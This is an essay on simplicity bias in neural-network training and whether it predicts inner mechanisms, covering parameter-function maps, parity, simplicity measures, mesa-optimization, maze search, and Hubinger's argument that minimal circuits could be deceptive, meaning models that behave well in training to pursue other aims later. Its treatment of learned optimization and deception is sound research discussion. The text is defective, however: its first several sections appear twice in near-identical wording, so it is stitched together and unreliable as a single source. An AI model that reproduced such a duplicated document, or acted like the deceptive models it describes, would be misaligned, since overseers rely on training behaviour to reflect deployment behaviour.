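# Simplicity bias in neural networks and whether it can predict their inner structure

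## Functions, algorithms and the preferences of training

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural-network training to settle on solutions that are simple, by some stated measure, when many solutions fit the training data equally well. Machine-learning researchers use it to explain why very large networks perform well on inputs that were not in their training data. Some writers on AI risk also conclude that training will tend to produce particular mechanisms inside a network, especially consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by modelling their outcomes and selecting those that score best by some objective. This second claim is about how a network arrives at its outputs rather than what the outputs are, and it needs much more support than the first.

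### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its parameters or weights. Once every parameter has a value, the formula turns any input (the pixels of an image, say) into an output (a label for the image). Training starts from random values. A loss function measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers on a set of examples, often by the squared difference. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, then repeats one small step many times: draw an example or a small batch at random, compute how the loss on it changes with each parameter, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols,

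θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − η ∇ℓᵢ(θₙ),

where θ stands for all the parameters together, ℓᵢ is the loss on the example drawn at that step, ∇ collects the slopes, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The rule contains no term for simplicity.

Large networks can fit almost anything. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) describe an experiment that showed this in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image collection with random ones and trained ordinary image networks on the result. The networks reached near-perfect accuracy on the training images but did badly on new ones, because the random labels had no pattern to learn. With the true labels, the same networks did well on both. A network flexible enough to memorize random labels could also memorize the true labels on the training images and give nonsense everywhere else.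 Such solutions have the same training loss as the good ones, but training on real data does not usually produce them.

Something other than the data must therefore determine which solution a network finds. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) call the factors that influence this inductive bias, and say that they remain poorly understood. Engineers add some of this bias on purpose. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) gives as examples weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the design of convolutional networks, which treat a pattern alike wherever it appears in an image. The rest arises unplanned from the architecture, the starting values and SGD itself. Saying that training "prefers" one solution is shorthand for the combined effect of these factors.

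### The prior over functions and the path of training

One way to study the bias without training is to draw a network's parameters θ at random and see which input-output function f it computes. Many parameter settings give the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others, so they turn up more often. This unevenness comes from the parameter-function map, which takes each setting to the function it computes. The prior over functions is the resulting probability distribution, where P(f) is the chance that a randomly drawn θ computes f. If training amounted to drawing networks from this prior and discarding every one that failed to fit the data, P(f) would determine how likely each remaining function was, and we wouldn't need to follow the training itself.

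Actual training need not work like that. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer image network on a standard set of small photographs and varied only the scale of the random starting weights. Under SGD with a low learning rate, every version passed 99.5% accuracy on the training images, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Extending training to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed this spread. A well-tuned recipe with a higher learning rate, weight decay and artificially varied images removed it. The experiment covers one dataset and one family of networks, and mainly measures accuracy. Still, it is evidence against attributing a single inductive bias to an architecture, because changing the recipe changed how much the starting weights still mattered after training.

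Dependence on the starting point is one part of path dependence, which is the degree to which the final network depends on the course of training and not only on the data and the inductive bias. The online essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes the two extremes. Where path dependence is high, what the network learns early can make later alternatives unnecessary, so predicting the result requires reasoning through training stage by stage. Where it is low, the inductive bias has what the essay calls a closed form, meaning that one can tell which of two mechanisms is more likely by inspecting them, for instance by counting their parts. Path dependence must be near the low extreme to justify inferring that training will probably produce a mechanism because it is simple. The essay mostly leaves open which extreme is closer to the truth, and the results of Das and colleagues suggest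 that the answer varies between training recipes.

### One function, many mechanisms

A network's parameters, the function they compute, and the algorithm by which they compute it are easy to confuse, but parity shows that one function can be computed by several algorithms. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. One algorithm looks up the string in a table that lists every string of length n with its answer. For twenty bits, the table has about a million rows. Another algorithm, a running exclusive-or, stores a single bit that starts at 0 and flips at every 1 as the string is read from left to right. On the string 1011, the stored bit goes 1, 1, 0, 1, so the answer is 1. A third algorithm counts the ones and checks whether the total is odd. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) describes a hand-built two-layer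 transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that recognizes parity from the number of ones and from position codes that alternate in sign between odd and even places.

The table and the running exclusive-or give identical answers on strings of length n, so no test of outputs on those strings can distinguish them. The table has no row for a string of length n + 1, but the running exclusive-or can process it by taking one more step. The practical reason to care about mechanism is that it determines what happens on inputs outside the range anyone has checked.

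Trained networks show this variety as well. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained thirty small recurrent networks on the running parity of six-bit strings. These networks read one symbol at a time and carry a hidden state forward. All thirty reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then copied the activity of hidden units from a run on one string into a run on another, and looked for the smallest set of units that made the output match the first string's parity more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. The networks may well all carry out the same running exclusive-or and differ only in how they store the bit, so I would not conclude that they learned three different algorithms. But perfect accuracy did not determine their internal layout.

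## Functions, algorithms and the preferences of training

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural-network training to settle on solutions that are simple, by some stated measure, when many solutions fit the training data equally well. Machine-learning researchers use it to explain why very large networks give good answers on inputs they were not trained on. Some writers on AI risk also conclude from it that training will tend to produce particular mechanisms inside a network, above all consequentialist reasoning, which means modelling the outcomes of possible actions and choosing the actions whose outcomes score best by some objective. This conclusion needs much more support than the researchers' explanation, because it concerns how a network arrives at its outputs and not just what those outputs are.

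### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its parameters or weights. Once every parameter has a value, the formula turns any input (the pixels of an image, say) into an output (a label for the image). Training starts from random values. A loss function measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers on a set of examples, often by the squared difference. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, then repeats one small step many times: draw an example or a small batch at random, compute how the loss on it changes with each parameter, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols,

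θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − η ∇ℓᵢ(θₙ),

where θ stands for all the parameters together, ℓᵢ is the loss on that step's example, ∇ collects the slopes, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The rule contains no term for simplicity.

Large networks can fit almost any training data. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) describe an experiment that showed this. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image collection with random ones and trained ordinary image networks on the result. The networks reached near-perfect accuracy on the training images but did badly on new ones, because random labels have no pattern to learn. With the true labels, the same networks did well on both. A network flexible enough to memorize random labels could also memorize the true labels on the training images and give nonsense on all other images.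 Such solutions have the same training loss as the good ones, but training on real data does not usually produce them.

The difference must therefore come from inductive bias, which *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines as the factors other than the data that influence which solutions a network discovers. The paper adds that these factors remain poorly understood. Engineers introduce some of this bias deliberately. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) gives as examples weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and the design of convolutional networks, which treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. The rest arises unplanned from the architecture, the starting values and SGD itself. Saying that training "prefers" one solution is shorthand for the combined effect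 of these biases.

### The prior over functions and the path of training

One way to study the bias without training the network is to draw its parameters θ at random and see which input-output function f it computes. The parameter-function map takes each parameter setting to the function it produces. Many settings give the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others, so they turn up more often. The resulting probability distribution is the prior over functions, where P(f) is the chance that a random θ computes f. If training amounted to drawing networks from this prior and discarding every one that failed to fit the data, P(f) would determine how likely each remaining function was, without any need to follow the training itself.

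Actual training need not work like that. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image network on a standard set of small photographs, varying only the scale of the random starting weights. Under SGD with a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, every version passed 99.5% accuracy on the training images, but accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training far longer, for 5,000 passes through the data, left this gap nearly unchanged. A well-tuned recipe with a higher learning rate, weight decay and artificially varied images removed it. The experiment covers one dataset and one family of networks, and it mainly measures accuracy. Still, it suggests that an architecture does not have a single inductive bias, since changing the recipe changed how much the starting weights affected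 the trained network.

Dependence on the starting point is one part of path dependence, the degree to which the final network depends on the particular course of training and not only on the data and the inductive bias. The online essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes the two extremes. When path dependence is high, what the network learns early can make later alternatives superfluous, so a forecaster has to reason through training stage by stage. When it is low, the inductive bias may have what the essay calls a closed form, meaning that one can tell which of two candidate mechanisms is likelier by inspecting them, for instance by counting their parts. Arguing that training will probably produce a mechanism because it is simple requires path dependence to be near the low extreme. The essay mostly leaves open where real training falls, and the results of Das and colleagues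 suggest that the answer varies with the training recipe.

### One function, many mechanisms

A network's parameters, the function they compute, and the algorithm by which they compute it are distinct, though easily confused. For example, several algorithms compute the parity of a string of bits, which is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. One looks up the answer in a table of every string of length n, which has about a million rows for twenty bits. Another, a running exclusive-or, stores a single bit that starts at 0, reads the string from left to right, and flips the stored bit at every 1. On the string 1011 the stored bit becomes 1, 1, 0, 1, so the answer is 1. A third method is to count the ones. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) constructs by hand a two-layer transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that recognizes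 parity using the number of ones and position codes that alternate in sign between odd and even positions.

The table and the running exclusive-or give identical answers on strings of length n, so testing their outputs on those strings cannot distinguish them. The table has no row for a string of length n + 1, but the running exclusive-or can process it by taking one more step. Mechanism matters in practice because it determines what happens on inputs outside the tested range.

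Trained networks also vary internally. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained thirty small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a hidden state forward, on the running parity of six-bit strings. All thirty reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then copied the activity of chosen hidden units from a run on one string into a run on another, and looked for the smallest set of units that, when copied, made the output match the first string's parity more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. Perfect accuracy therefore did not determine the internal layout. This does not show that the networks learned three different algorithms, since all thirty may well carry out the same running exclusive-or and differ only in how they store the bit.

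Parameters can differ even more freely while the function stays fixed. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, passes its input on when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise; write r(t) for this. Since r(t) − r(−t) = t, two neurons are enough to compute a linear function u·x, as r(u·x) − r(−u·x). Given four neurons, one can split u into any two vectors v + w and use

r(v·x) − r(−v·x) + r(w·x) − r(−w·x) = u·x.

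There are infinitely many such splits, and they all give the same output on every input. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, point out that SGD started at any of these splits never moves, because each fits exactly and every gradient there is zero. They also prove that SGD from sufficiently small starting weights, on inputs with a Gaussian distribution, turns every neuron towards either u or −u. The loss is zero at all the alternatives too, so the path SGD takes, rather than the loss, explains this outcome.

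A network's representations, the patterns of activity in its hidden layers, lie between its parameters and its function. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied how much these can vary in a two-layer linear network, whose output is W₂W₁x, without changing the function. Inserting any invertible matrix Q gives (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x, which leaves the output unchanged but turns the hidden activity into QW₁x. This allows so much variation that they could choose a perfect solution to a small classification task in which the hidden activities for the various items trace the shape of an elephant. Among the perfect solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights, however, the hidden activity can vary only by rotation and reflection, and the data determine how similar any two hidden patterns are. In this very simple network, a bias towards small squared weights would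 therefore make it possible to predict those similarities, but a bias towards another kind of simplicity might not.

### Measures of simplicity

Five families of measure recur in the literature, and they do not even apply to the same kind of object.

| Measure | What counts as simple | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | a short program or code | a function, or the algorithm a network uses |
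| Smoothness, low frequency | outputs that change slowly as inputs change | a function |
| Small norm, low rank | small weights, or weight matrices with few independent directions | parameters |
| Few effective parameters | little of the network taken up by the job | parameters and the algorithm they implement |
| Short running time | few steps from input to output | an algorithm |

The ideal measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. No procedure can compute it in general, so researchers use substitutes such as the size of a compressed file. To measure frequency, *Neural Redshift* (2024) breaks a function into sine waves and averages their frequencies, weighting each by the strength of its wave. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), uses the term "parameter simplicity" for the count of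 effective parameters. He favours this measure over the length of a rewritten program because parameters are a resource that SGD actually has to allocate.

The first row of the table is ambiguous because a simple function can be computed by a complicated algorithm. Parity has a short description even when a network computes it with a lookup table, which is a long algorithm. Evidence that training favours functions with short descriptions is therefore not yet evidence that trained networks contain short programs.

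A single object can also be simple by one measure and complex by another. One line of code can generate a square wave that jumps between +1000 and −1000 every hundred steps, but the wave is not smooth. A random walk in tiny steps is smooth in the sense that neighbouring values are always close, but writing it down requires recording every coin toss. Parity, like the square wave, has a short description but is not smooth. As *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) notes, flipping any one bit flips the answer, which gives parity the highest possible sensitivity. *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models* (2026) gives the opposite case, a weighted sum with randomly chosen weights, in which no two inputs interact but almost every choice of weights is incompressible. Running time and description length can also conflict, since a parity table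 needs only one lookup, while the much shorter running exclusive-or needs n steps in sequence. A low parameter count does not guarantee simplicity either. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter but can match every possible labelling of any number of suitably placed points.

Different measures of simplicity conflict fairly seldom on small Boolean functions (those that take a few bits to one bit). *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports that compressed size, the length of the shortest logical expression and two measures of sensitivity all correlate with the probability that a random network computes the function. This supports claims about typical functions more than a prediction about one mechanism, which may be an exception. Parity is one such exception. If the answer depends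 on the parity of k bits hidden among n, naming those k bits takes on the order of k log n bits of description. But *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) reports that, for methods that tolerate some noise in the data, the computation researchers believe necessary to find them grows like n raised to a multiple of k, which is little better than trying every subset. The problem is a standard hard one, though it would be easy if gradient descent found whatever had a short description.

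Carlsmith warns against a further usage, "trivial simplicity", in which a "simpler" solution just means one with higher prior probability. "Training favours simple solutions" is then true by definition and predicts nothing.

### Short in which language?

A program's length depends on the language it is in. The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates with LISP and Python. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

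K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c.

This is because one can write a single interpreter for B in A and put it in front of any B program. The constant c is the length of that interpreter. It does not depend on x, so it becomes negligible for very long objects.

For short sequences, the constant introduced by the choice of language can outweigh everything else. *LT^2C^2* (2013) observes that for any given sequence there is some machine on which that sequence has minimal complexity. In a passage reproduced in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov supposed that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That is precise enough to discuss the complexity of *War and Peace*, but if the shortest programs for two candidate mechanisms differ by only a few dozen bits, a change of language can reverse their ranking. Carlsmith says that he does not know when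 such constants matter for arguments about what SGD selects, and he does not assume that the various measures all track one objective simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues go further, arguing that which individual models are simple always depends on the encoding and that the choice of language is itself part of the inductive bias. If they are right, anyone who forecasts from description length needs to explain in which language a given architecture and training recipe favor short descriptions.

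### Five grades of prediction

Forecasts about a network, made before training, can be more or less detailed. In ascending order of detail they may concern:

1. Overall accuracy: what share of new inputs the network will get right.
2. The function on new inputs: which answer it will give to particular inputs, including inputs unlike those in training.
3. Representations: what information the hidden activity will carry, and in what arrangement.
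4. The algorithm: by which steps the network will get from input to output.
5. Goals: whether the network will contain an objective by which it scores possible actions, and what that objective will be.

Suppose a network is about to learn parity. A forecast of the first grade might be that it will reach 99% accuracy on new strings, and a forecast of the second might give its answers on strings longer than any in training. A forecast about representations might be that two hidden units will hold the parity of the bits read so far. A forecast about the algorithm might be that the network will update this parity bit by bit instead of counting the ones at the end. Nothing in this example corresponds to the fifth grade, and many networks may have nothing that corresponds to it either.

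An algorithm determines a function, and a function determines accuracy on any given set of inputs, but different functions can have the same accuracy, and different algorithms can compute the same function. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies a similar distinction to existing networks, requiring an explanation to match the algorithm as well as the outputs. Goals are somewhat separate from the other grades. A chess program can search through moves in the same way whether it scores positions by how close they are to winning or to losing, so correctly predicting that training will produce search would not establish what the search is for.

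## The argument that consequentialist reasoning is a simple algorithm

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the best-known argument for predicting a mechanism from simplicity bias. They argued, roughly, that a search procedure can be a very compact way to write down a complicated policy (a rule that assigns an action to every situation), and that training favours compact solutions.

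"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". SGD is an optimizer by this definition, since it searches through parameter settings for ones with low loss. If SGD, the base optimizer, produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", as opposed to "meta". The definition concerns internal structure, not behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Consequentialist reasoning is mesa-optimization over actions or plans, and predicting that a network will use it does not settle which objective the network would have.

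### The compression argument

In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some tasks require a complicated policy, which would be very long if someone wrote it out case by case.
2. A search procedure together with an objective can generate the same policy as it runs, and the procedure and the objective are both short.
3. Among solutions that perform well, training favours those with short descriptions.
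4. On such tasks, therefore, training will tend to find the search procedure.

Hubinger and colleagues qualify this with "all else being equal", and they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Their examples of suitable tasks are chess, Go and shogi, which have an enormous number of positions but a single strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, that works in all of them. Search has no such advantage in tic-tac-toe because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly.

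The paper also contains a separate argument from the diversity of the task, which needs no simplicity bias at all. Suppose an environment has N different instances, each of which requires a completely distinct policy. The base optimizer has a total of P bits of "optimization power" to spend, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. It can spend this power on tuning the policy directly, in which case each instance gets only a share, or it can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of searching whenever it runs. The total that benefits each instance is

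(P − f(x)) / N + x.

The best x is the one at which another bit of search takes N bits to build. For example, suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². With four instances, the best choice is x = 2, which gives 26 bits per instance, a small gain over the 25 without search. With twenty instances, the best choice is x = 10, which gives 10 bits per instance, compared with 5. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most important assumption is that every instance needs its own policy, because this rules out any rule of thumb that works in many instances.

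### Solving mazes by table and by search

A maze makes the claim about length concrete. Take an n by n grid in which every square is open or blocked, except for the exit, which occupies a fixed corner and is always open. The task is to give the next move (up, down, left or right) on a shortest route to the exit from any open square that has one. Since n² − 1 squares can vary, there are 2^(n²−1) mazes. A table needs a move for each of the n² squares in each maze, and a move takes 2 bits, so the table's length is

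2^(n²−1) × n² × 2 = n² · 2^(n²) bits.

Breadth-first search computes the move instead. Starting at the exit, it marks every open neighbour, then every unmarked open neighbour of those squares, and so on until it reaches the current square. The square from which it reached the current one lies on a shortest route to the exit, so that square is the next move. A plain version in Python takes fewer than 400 characters, or 3,200 bits at eight bits per character, whatever the size of the grid.

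| Grid | Length of the table | Length of the search program | Steps to use the table | Neighbour checks in the search, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 64 bits | under 3,200 bits | 1 | 16 |
| 3 × 3 | 4,608 bits | under 3,200 bits | 1 | 36 |
| 5 × 5 | about 839 million bits | under 3,200 bits | 1 | 100 |
| 10 × 10 | about 1.3 × 10³² bits | under 3,200 bits | 1 | 400 |

The lookup table is shorter than the search program on the smallest grid but far longer on a 5 by 5 grid. Counting the Python interpreter as part of the program would add many millions of bits, but would only raise the size at which the table becomes longer to somewhere around 5 by 5. The search is slower at every size because it makes up to 4n² checks on an n by n grid, while the table needs a single lookup if the maze and current square are treated as an address. In this example, search saves an exponential amount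 of space but takes modestly more time.

Hubinger and colleagues use a more extreme maze example, in which the training environment contains only one maze. Listing every turn of a long route takes many bits, whereas a general path-finder is short, so a base optimizer that selects for short programs might find one that solves all mazes. They specify that the maze must be long and complicated enough, and by the figures above it must be quite large. A route that covers half the squares of an n-by-n grid has n²/2 moves and takes n² bits to list, which exceeds 3,200 bits only when the grid reaches about 57 by 57.

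As with parity, the table and the search can compute the same function, so the argument needs a bias towards short algorithms and not just towards functions with short descriptions. The table is also an unrealistic alternative to search. There are about 6 × 10²⁹ mazes on a 10 by 10 grid, no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of them, and a network that had only stored its training examples would fail on new ones. A more realistic alternative is a set of heuristics, which are rules that exploit regularities in the task. For example, the rule "keep one hand on the wall" always leads to the exit in a maze without loops, though seldom by the shortest route, and the walker only has to remember which way they are facing. This rule is a short program, and it doesn't compare candidate routes. Pressure towards compression is therefore a reason to expect general rules instead of memorized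 cases, but search is only one kind of general rule.

### Short programs and the weights of a network

The claim that training favours short programs has drawn the most criticism. Critics point out that Kolmogorov complexity ignores time and memory. Human programmers often write the shortest program that works because their own time is limited, and when computing power is unlimited that program is often an explicit search. SGD, however, adjusts the parameters of a computation whose depth, width and memory the engineers have already fixed. Within these limits a shorter program has no obvious benefit, and the operations used to examine candidates could have been used for a better direct rule. On this view gradient descent will usually produce heuristics, except in tasks like randomly generated mazes, which have few regularities to exploit. The objection applies only to search that compares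 candidates. Training might well produce goal-directed control like that of a thermostat, which compares the current temperature with a target and acts on the difference.

Hubinger and colleagues themselves mention a contrast that supports the critics. Evolution shapes a brain only indirectly, through DNA, and this "information funnel" creates pressure to compress the brain's structure. Deep learning has no such funnel because it sets the weights directly. In their account, model capacity, meaning the range of algorithms a network can represent, has opposing effects. A larger network has room for more algorithms, including optimizers, but training has to get as much performance as possible out of each parameter when capacity is tight.

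Defenders of the argument reply that SGD can favour short programs without measuring their length, because shorter programs occupy more of parameter space. A mechanism that fixes k bits' worth of a network's parameters and leaves the rest free occupies a fraction 2^(−k) of the space, so one that fixes a hundred more bits occupies a region 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller. A process that starts at a random point and stops at the first good solution should usually end up in the larger region. Defenders add that this is also the standard reason for thinking that oversized networks generalize.

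The reply is plausible, but k counts bits of weights, not characters of Python. A Python program reuses the same few lines for every round of the flood. A single pass through an ordinary feed-forward network has no loops, so each round needs its own layer with its own weights, and the number of bits needed to specify the search grows with the number of rounds. The reply also requires many parameter settings to give the same function. A network that consists of a single matrix W and outputs Wx has exactly one setting per function, so no function takes up more volume than another. Even in a redundant network, a large region of good parameters might contain many different bundles of heuristics with similar outputs, which together could take up more volume than search does. Deciding between these possibilities would require estimates of the volumes in a particular architecture, which the compression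 argument doesn't provide.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Hubinger in which "languages" optimizers are simple, and suggested the sum of squared weights and the number of layers as candidates. Hubinger said he did not know. He guessed that writing a search procedure into a network's weights is not very hard, and agreed that a preference for fewer layers would make search less likely.

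### How many layers search takes

A network of fixed depth can take only a fixed number of steps. If each layer could extend the flood by only one square, a winding route of fifty moves across a 10 by 10 grid would take about fifty layers. But a network can work on all squares at once and join partial routes, which takes far fewer layers.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, worked out exactly how many layers a simplified transformer needs for a related problem. The task is to say which pairs of points in a network of points and links (a graph) have a path between them. Each layer multiplies together three copies of what earlier layers have computed, so it can join three stretches of known path into one. The reach triples with every layer, and L layers can handle every graph in which no two connected points are more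 than 3^L links apart. The researchers also prove that, with non-negative weights, no such network can handle all graphs beyond that limit. By this count, four layers would be enough to detect a route of fifty moves, since 3⁴ is 81, though picking the first move would take some further computation.

Search therefore requires layers, but a network can find paths through a graph using far fewer layers than the paths have steps. This works only if the input contains the whole graph and the network has a place for each point. Chess does not allow this. If every position had thirty legal moves, looking four moves ahead would mean examining 810,000 lines of play, and a network that did so in one pass would need somewhere to hold them. Hubinger and colleagues argue that memory makes optimization more likely, because a recurrent network can save intermediate results and continue from them at the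 next time step, which relaxes the limit on running time.

### Reaching search by small steps

Even if search is short and fits into the available layers, SGD has to find it in small steps. Hubinger and colleagues call an algorithm reachable if a path of roughly steady improvement leads to it. They worry that optimization algorithms may be hard to reach, because much of the machinery might have to be in place before any of it improves performance. Breadth-first search looks easier to reach than most, because a search that spreads only two squares already solves every maze position within two moves of the exit, and each further round solves more.

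Experiments suggest that whether training can reach a search algorithm depends heavily on the training data. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports on small six-layer transformers trained to find the next step on a path from a start point to a goal in a graph with one-way links. It measures difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps one has to search before the right choice becomes clear. Graphs generated by simple random sampling usually have a lookahead of one or two, and a network trained on them did badly on harder cases, even at lookaheads such as five that occurred in its training data. Another network, trained on a "balanced" set in which all lookaheads were equally common and shortcuts were useless, was close to perfect on every test set. When the researchers capped the training lookahead at 12, the network also managed 13 and 14 but nothing beyond. Inside the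 successful networks, they found evidence of a parallel search in which the network stores, at each point's position, the set of points reachable from it, and successive layers merge these sets.

The network could have implemented a short search algorithm in both cases, since the architecture and the task were the same. Whether training found it depended on how often the examples rewarded looking further ahead. This fits the diversity argument better than it fits a general preference for short programs. The task also became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not help. The paper's conclusion that larger transformers will not learn to search with standard training is an extrapolation from very small models, and I give it less weight than the comparison between training sets.

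Ye and colleagues found a similar dependence and partly explain it. They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of twenty points, and the networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. They failed nearly every time on graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, even though the longest path has nine links, which is within the 3^L limit for two layers. Ye and colleagues show that the weights of their simplified model split into an algorithmic part, which joins up paths, and a heuristic part, which predicts that two points are connected if both have many links. Training on graphs within the limit strengthens the algorithmic part, while training on graphs beyond it strengthens the heuristic. When they removed the graphs beyond the limit, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the exact algorithm.

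The exact algorithm is about as simple as weights can be, since setting each layer's attention matrix to the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) is enough to implement it. The model still learned the heuristic. However, this is not a clean test of simplicity bias, which is supposed to decide only between solutions that fit the data equally well. On graphs beyond the limit, the algorithm makes errors that the heuristic can reduce.

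### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* offers a useful way of stating what is in dispute. A direct optimizer works out an answer afresh for each situation s, by looking for the action a with the highest score:

a*(s) = argmaxₐ U(s, a).

Breadth-first search and the tree search in a chess program are direct in this sense. An amortized optimizer instead learns a function π_θ from many examples of situations and good answers, then outputs π_θ(s) when given a situation s. Most of the computation happens during training, and all later uses draw on its results. Nearly all current machine learning is amortized, including image classifiers and language models.

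Direct and amortized optimizers behave differently in unfamiliar situations. With enough computing time, a direct optimizer can find actions quite unlike any it has taken before, whereas an amortized optimizer depends on how well its learned function generalizes. Many systems combine the two. The Go program AlphaGo uses a learned network to suggest promising moves and a tree search to examine them. Millidge expects future general-purpose systems to be mostly amortized hybrids, because amortization needs much less computation at run time, but he says he is highly uncertain.

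In these terms, the compression argument implies that amortized training will produce a direct optimizer inside the learned function. Millidge thinks this is possible where solving the problem directly is the best way to get the right answer. But he thinks current architectures make a powerful direct optimizer hard to build within a single pass, because they have a fixed number of layers and no natural support for branching search. Others doubt that anyone knows what architecture a direct optimizer requires, because a large feed-forward network can compute so much.

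Millidge also distinguishes search within one pass from search spread over several. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and reads its earlier output before producing the next, so it can store intermediate results in its own text. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can therefore take many more steps than it has layers. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, the small networks needed less depth when they could write out intermediate steps, although they still had trouble with larger graphs. A forecast based on the depth of a single pass may therefore be of little use for a system that works through thousands of passes.

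### Penalizing running time

If search is short to describe but slow to run, rewarding speed might prevent it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that penalizing description length favours mesa-optimizers, while penalizing running time works against them because it favours heuristics that the base optimizer has worked out in advance. They speculatively conjecture that, among Boolean circuits (networks of elementary logic gates) that solve a given problem, neither the shallowest nor the one with the fewest gates can be a mesa-optimizer.

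The maze example suggests that these two kinds of circuit are quite different. A large table can be shallow, so a penalty on depth alone may favour it. But the table needs an exponential number of gates, while the number needed to carry out the flood grows only as a power of n. On a large grid, the circuit with the fewest gates is certainly not the full table, and it may well resemble the flood.

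Hubinger later argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that a penalty on running time cannot guarantee safety either. A deceptive model, in his sense, behaves well in training because this helps it pursue something else later, though the formal argument covers harmful generalization more broadly. Since deception requires extra thinking, the fastest solution might seem bound to be free of it. The argument against this goes as follows:

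1. Some collections of tasks are so varied that the fastest way to handle them all is to learn. "Classify this image, given these training examples" is one such family of tasks.
2. Take the smallest circuit that performs well enough on the whole collection. It contains a learning procedure, which finds a model for each task and then runs it.
3. That circuit has to find good models quickly, but nothing requires the models it finds to be the fastest ones. If the procedure favours short models instead, it may pick a deceptive model on some task.
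4. Now combine the collection into a single environment that begins by drawing one of the tasks at random. Good performance in this environment is the same thing as good performance on the collection, so the same circuit is still the smallest. There is then a single environment whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

The conclusion assumes that the smallest circuit learns and that its learning goes wrong on at least one task. A commenter on the post questioned the first assumption, asking why the fastest program would search for a policy when it could contain the right one from the start. Hubinger replied that storing answers becomes impractical once there are enough tasks. For a large enough set of convex functions (bowl-shaped curves with a single lowest value), for example, it is hard to see how a table of minimum points could beat a procedure like gradient descent. The commenter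 accepted that a table would lose but still expected good direct heuristics to win, which is the same disagreement as in the maze. According to another comment, the proof uses nothing specific to deception, so it would work equally well for any other behaviour. The argument does establish that a speed penalty on the outer system need not carry over to whatever that system learns, but not how often trained networks contain learning algorithms of their own.

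### Making the argument testable

According to the compression argument, search becomes more likely as tasks grow more diverse. Hubinger added in the interview that more computing power, in training or in running the model, should have the same effect. Neither claim specifies how much diversity or computing power is needed, so almost any single result is compatible with both. If a network turns out to use heuristics, for example, its training data might have had too little diversity.

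A stricter version of the argument would first choose a measure of length that applies to the weights of a given architecture, such as the number of bits of precision the weights need. Before training, a defender of the argument would use that measure to estimate the lengths of the search procedure and the best competing heuristic. For mazes, the defender might predict that networks of a certain size switch from wall-following rules to flood-fill search once the training mazes pass a certain level of variety. Both solutions would have to fit the training data equally well, because if search scored better, its appearance would only show that training lowers the loss.

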